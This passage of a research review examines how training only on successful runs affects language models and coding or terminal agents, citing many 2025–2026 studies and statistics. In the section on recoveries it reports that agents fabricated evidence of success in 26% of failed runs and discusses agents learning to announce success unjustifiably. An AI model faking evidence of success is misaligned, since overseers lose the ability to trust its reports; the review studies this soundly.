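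Most of those leads were already present at 10%, though, so they are weak evidence of resistance to false patterns. The change from 10% to 90% is better evidence. The planted words and dates hardly affected any method. In the two document tasks where the pattern clearly hurt, SFT lost 12 and 36 percentage points, while DPO lost less than 3 in each. This suggests an advantage for using failures, but SFT also had a higher learning rate and made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one. DPO may have lost less partly because it learned less from the data.

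The failures used in the experiment were also unhelpful, because failures can reveal a useless feature only if they contain it too. When the pattern was a word or a date, the rejected answers in the affected pairs never contained it, so comparing them with the correct answers would strengthen the false connection.

### Which failures help

A failure is most useful when it starts the same way as a success and differs at the step that decided the result. Because both attempts share the problem and the earlier steps, a cue that appears in both can't explain why one failed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) makes the related argument that plausible wrong solutions teach models more than obvious errors do.

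Failures can also help when they aren't contrasted with successes. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) compares models trained on right solutions with models trained on wrong ones. On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, all five models scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on wrong solutions, while their mathematics averages differed by less than 5 points between the two kinds of training. But a model can't learn which steps were wrong by imitating wrong solutions, so this benefit probably has little to do with removing false connections.

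Even ideal pairs can't remove a dependency that works on the training tasks. In the first programming example, a model that sees a comment revealing the output succeeds 90% of the time with or without the sound method. The method appears in half of the successes and half of the failures on those tasks, so its advantage is zero. On tasks without a comment, it appears in 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Training on exact advantages would make the model use the method almost always when there is no comment but still only half the time when there is one, so its dependency on the comment would grow. Correcting this requires tasks where the comment is wrong, and if the training set included them, the successes alone would also favour the sound method.

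### What it costs

Estimating the value of every step takes a lot of computation. With five continuations from each step of a ten-step solution, the model writes as much text as in about 25 full solutions. For eight wrong solutions per problem, that is about 200 full solutions, twice the 100 attempts that Setlur and colleagues sampled for RFT. This number grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 200-step solutions would require text equal to about 4,000 full solutions per problem. The eightfold gain is in training problems, not computing time. Setlur and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 processors.

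Because this takes so many resources, researchers have looked for alternatives, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods for assigning credit within attempts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling around mistakes. The model finds the first mistake in a failed attempt, goes back to just before it, and writes several new continuations. Training then compares the results and updates the model only on the new text. The paper proves that if a clearly better step exists at a fraction p of the points the model reaches, knowing exactly where those points are reduces the samples needed for its guarantee by a factor of 1/p², or 100 if p is 10%. A real model locates its mistakes imperfectly, but the method still beat standard reinforcement learning across ten tests and learned two to three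 times as fast on programming tasks.

On very hard problems, even targeted sampling may find nothing. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model succeeded 0.07% of the time whether it restarted just before its first mistake or continued after it, so sampling would hardly ever show that the mistake mattered. The researchers then had the model compare its attempt with a reference solution and write a single corrected step. It succeeded 1.56% of the time when continuing from that step, compared with 0.17% when it wrote the correction without the reference. Training on these corrections and then applying reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems by nearly 14%. As in STaR's rationalization, the corrections rely on information that the trained model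 won't have, although the researchers discarded any that contained the final answer.

The two methods that need less computation look for mistakes in failed attempts, but they don't search successful attempts for useless steps such as the doubling in Betty's problem. Those steps were the original reason to worry about filtering. Of the methods described here, only the fuller version of Setlur and colleagues' procedure searches for them, and it has to sample continuations from successful attempts as well as failed ones.

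## What discarding failed runs does to agents

An agent that repairs software may take a hundred steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Discarding a failed run removes all of those steps, including the sound ones. This could harm a trained agent in two ways. It may lack a skill, such as diagnosing a broken installation, because no kept run shows it. It may also have a spurious dependency, so that something irrelevant, such as how long the run has lasted, affects what it does next. Examples that show a missing skill can teach it, but correcting a spurious dependency takes examples in which relying on the irrelevant cue leads to the wrong action. Most of the evidence on agents concerns missing skills.

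### Shorter runs and easier tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs by three coding agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The table gives the average number of steps on two versions of SWE-bench, where each thought, action or result counts as a step.

| Agent | Lite, successes | Lite, failures | Verified, successes | Verified, failures |
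|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 61 | 80 | 54 | 99 |
| SWE-agent | 158 | 178 | 152 | 180 |
| Prometheus | 87 | 136 | 147 | 221 |

Failed runs were between 13% and 83% longer than successful ones, so a model trained only on successes would learn from shorter runs. But the difference may partly reflect difficulty, because an agent's successes and failures came from different issues, and runs on harder issues probably take more steps and fail more often.

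Differences in task difficulty alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts at easy tasks and 500 at hard ones. Every easy attempt takes 40 steps and 80% succeed, while every hard attempt takes 100 steps and 20% succeed. Successes then average 52 steps and failures 88, although length is unrelated to success within either kind of task.

Failing can also make a run longer. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,794 runs by seven models on 89 command-line tasks. The median failed run had 27 steps, but the error that decided the result came at a median of step 7. Agents stopped soon after a run could no longer succeed in only 18% of cases. In the others they carried on, for example by repairing the wrong problem or repeating an approach that had already failed.

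A fairer test of length compares runs on the same tasks. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small "student" models on command-line runs by stronger "teacher" models. One teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted each of about 1,100 hard tasks five times. The researchers trained students on either its shortest or its longest successful run for each task. The short runs averaged 8.9 turns and the long ones 12.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 13.9% after training on the short runs and 12.7% after training on the long ones. With three attempts per task, that difference is about three solved attempts out of 267. Favouring short runs on the same tasks therefore seems to do little harm.

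Losing the hard tasks is a more serious problem. If every attempt at a task fails, a success filter removes that task from the training data, along with any skill that only this kind of task requires. *FailForge* collects these tasks and turns their failed runs into additional training material.

Easy tasks could also create a spurious dependency. An agent trained mostly on short runs might learn to declare its work finished after about 50 steps, and then do so on hard tasks too, much as the habit of skipping the unit check could spread from easy problems to hard ones. None of these studies tested for this, but one way to do so would be to pad an unfinished run with harmless steps. If the padding alone made the agent stop, it would be relying on length, whereas if it kept working but couldn't find the bug, it would be missing a skill.

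### The recoveries that remain

Discarding failed runs still leaves many examples of agents recovering from errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs (about 433 of 610), while all 1,184 failed runs contained an error that the agent didn't overcome. Filtering would therefore reduce the share of runs containing errors from 90% to 71%.

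The runs left after filtering also show better responses to errors. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. By these figures, filtering would raise the share of runs with such a response from about 56% to 92%. It would also remove the 26% of failed runs in which the agent fabricated evidence of success, provided the task's tests caught the deception.

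Filtering makes recovery from errors look more likely than it is. About 27% of the runs with an error eventually succeeded, but all of the kept ones did. The kept recoveries are also short, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed attempts at recovery. The kept runs therefore include few long repairs and no examples of an agent correctly reporting that it couldn't finish, so they don't teach a model when to give up. If the model also learns that announcing success at the end is always justified, it has learned a false connection of the kind found in the padlock experiment.

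### Training on the failures

Student models can learn a good deal from failed runs if they are large enough. Yang and colleagues trained students on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 and compared them with students trained on successful runs. The table shows their average success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training runs | Number | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% | 3.4% |
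| Claude Opus 4.6, successes | 8,100 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failures | 2,500 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successes | 8,100 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successes without error messages | 1,700 | 7.9% | 19.1% |

DeepSeek's successes produced a better student than its 2,500 failures at both model sizes. Even the 1,700 successes without any error messages worked better than the failures. Students trained on those 1,700 had seen almost no explicit recoveries, yet the larger one scored only 1.5 points below the student trained on all the successes. The 32B student did slightly better after DeepSeek's failures than after 8,100 successes by another teacher, but the gap is only about two solved attempts out of 267, and the teacher and the amount of data both differ.

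The 8B student gained only one point from training on the failures. Either it couldn't pick out the useful steps in failed runs, or 2,500 runs were too few for it.

*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on successful runs with training on the same number of unfiltered runs from the same teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 5,723 generated tasks and succeeded at about 2,300. Students trained only on the successes scored 10.1% with 8 billion parameters and 15.7% with 14 billion. Students trained on the same number of runs, not restricted to successes, scored 12.4% and 18.0%. Students trained on all 5,723 runs scored 15.7% and 21.3%.

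Cheng and colleagues suggest that the failures cover harder tasks and contain more correction and recovery. Both explanations concern missing skills. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would have to train on successes and failures from the same tasks. The experiment also didn't test whether the students relied on irrelevant cues.

Training the model to avoid the failed runs produced worse scores, 9.0% and 14.6%. This training penalized the many correct steps in those runs along with the mistakes, a problem that step-level credit is meant to fix.

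### Habits that a success check can't see

A successful run may also be a poor example to copy. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the four teachers that Yang and colleagues tested, but it produced the weakest students. They attribute this to how seldom Opus looked before acting. In its successful runs, 2.5% of actions followed an inspection of the same file or folder, compared with 13.4% in DeepSeek's successful runs and 14.1% in DeepSeek's failed runs.

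The researchers then told Opus to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything. Its share rose to 6.6%, and the 32B student trained on the new runs scored 19.5% instead of 15.4%. One possible reason is that a strong model can often guess what a file contains, while a student that copies the edit without the inspection lacks the knowledge that made the guess safe. The problem would then be hidden information as well as a missing skill.

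*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) makes a related comparison between agents that fine-tune other models. An agent trained on runs selected for good behaviour scored 30.66 overall, while one trained on runs selected by outcome scored 26.13. The outcome-trained agent produced improvements in eight of the 12 settings, one more than the other agent, but in two settings it never completed a successful training run. The other agent completed at least one in every setting.

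### Keeping setbacks in view

Developers can train an agent on a run without having it imitate every step. *AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent trained on long runs in which a teacher repeatedly improves a solution to a machine learning or programming task. The teacher has hours to work on each task and sees a score after every submission.

1. They keep a run if its best score is high enough and the agent followed the task's rules. Individual rounds may fail.
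2. They leave failed experiments, drops in score and abandoned approaches in the text that the model reads.
3. They train the model to reproduce only the decisions that make progress, such as diagnosing a failure, repairing it or changing strategy.
4. They exclude steps that achieve nothing, such as checking repeatedly on a job that is still running.

The model can therefore learn to respond to a setback without learning to cause one. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that call software tools.

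On MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine learning competitions, AREX-2 won a medal 81.8% of the time. The model it started from won one 68.2% of the time with the same written guidance and number of rounds. The 13.6-point gain shows that the training helped, but not that leaving setbacks visible in the training runs was the reason. Testing that would require comparing AREX-2 with a model trained on the same runs with the setbacks removed, and with another trained to imitate the setbacks too.

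The method depends on judging well which steps make progress. When Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's inspection steps in view but stopped training the students to produce them, the 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. A rule that treated inspection as a lack of progress would therefore remove one of the most useful skills in the data. *Trajectory2Gym* sensibly counts rereading a file as useful if the file may have changed in between.

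AREX-2 still filters runs by outcome, because it discards those that never reach a high score. All the setbacks in its training data come from runs that ended well, so the model could still learn to overestimate how well its repairs will work.

### When a record of failure does harm

Failures left in an agent's context can also make it perform worse. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of error-free runs, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. As with run length, task difficulty could explain much of this gap.

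To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions that hadn't changed anything in the simulated home. The model then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more.

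Only the history changed and the right next action stayed the same, so the model evidently depended on irrelevant history. But the experiment doesn't show that success filtering caused this. Testing that would require making the same insertions for two models, one trained only on successes and the other on all runs. The inserted failures were also deliberately uninformative, whereas agents can often learn from a real setback what to try next.

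Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward agents for making valid tool calls as well as for completing the task. In ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 41.2% with this reward, compared with 31.2% when it was rewarded for success alone. In runs that contained errors, its success rate rose from 21.0% to 52.4%, so learning to avoid errors didn't make the model worse at recovering from them. With a smaller model on visual tasks, however, the success rate in runs with errors fell from 19.4% to 10.7%.

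A failure that was only bad luck can also mislead an agent. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with written memory rather than training. The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

In one experiment, a model read about a previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one saved note. When the better tool had just failed by chance and the note was the lesson from that failure, the 11 models tested chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average. With an irrelevant note instead, they did so 0.4% of the time.

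The reverse case, in which the worse tool had succeeded by luck, showed no detectable effect. The models chose that tool 0.4% of the time when given the lesson from its success and 0.3% of the time when given an irrelevant note.

The rate for unlucky failures varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was also much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent, so without that statement some models may have reasonably suspected that the better tool had developed a fault. Using the same writing instruction for successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, cut the average rate from 11.6% to 3.1%.

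*Lessons from Luck* gives a reason to be careful about what agents write down after a failure, but little evidence about whether to train them only on successes. The models in the paper could check each lesson against hundreds of past results, which a model trained on filtered runs can't do. In the gambling example from the section on luck, imitating lucky successes did harm because the training data left out the losses.

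### How many runs a fair test needs

Many of these differences are too small to trust. Han (2026) notes in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* that 7-billion-parameter models solve only about 1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Han estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement would require more than 3,000 issues for each model, but the benchmark has only 500.

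A standard approximation gives the number of independent attempts needed per model to detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with the same 80% chance and a 5% false-alarm rate:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This calculation gives about 2,300 attempts for Han's case, so Han's estimate is on the cautious side. For the 8B students in *Terminal-World*, which scored 10.1% with successes alone and 12.4% with the reduced set, it gives about 3,100. Those students differed by two of the test's 89 tasks, as did the 14B students. Detecting the gap between 15.4% and 16.1% in Yang and colleagues' experiment would take more than 40,000 attempts, and detecting the gap between DeepSeek's failures and successes, 16.1% and 20.6%, would take about 1,200. Comparing models task by task can reduce these numbers, but not enough to make a two-task difference convincing.

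Han avoided this problem by measuring how well models predicted the steps in 200 held-out runs, which is more precise than counting solved issues. A model trained on 500 successful runs had a loss of 0.479. A model trained on 500 randomly chosen runs, about half of them failures, had a loss of 0.474, a difference well within chance. Doubling the random set to 1,000 runs lowered the loss to 0.414. Discarding the failures from 1,000 runs leaves about 480, so on this measure having fewer runs matters far more than whether they were all successful.

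Han also selected successful runs by a quality score that mainly reflected how rarely the agent repeated a failed action. With 500 training runs, this lowered the loss by only 0.7% compared with random selection, and Han estimates that detecting an effect that small would take about 2,800 test runs. With 2,000 training runs, the improvement was 3.6% and statistically significant. But the test runs were the top tenth by the same score. On test runs not chosen for high scores, the two models had nearly the same loss, 0.3943 with the selected data and 0.3939 with the random data.

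A model could clearly improve on this loss and still rely on a misleading cue, because the cue does predict the next step in recorded runs, just as the dashboard light predicted braking in the recordings of human drivers.
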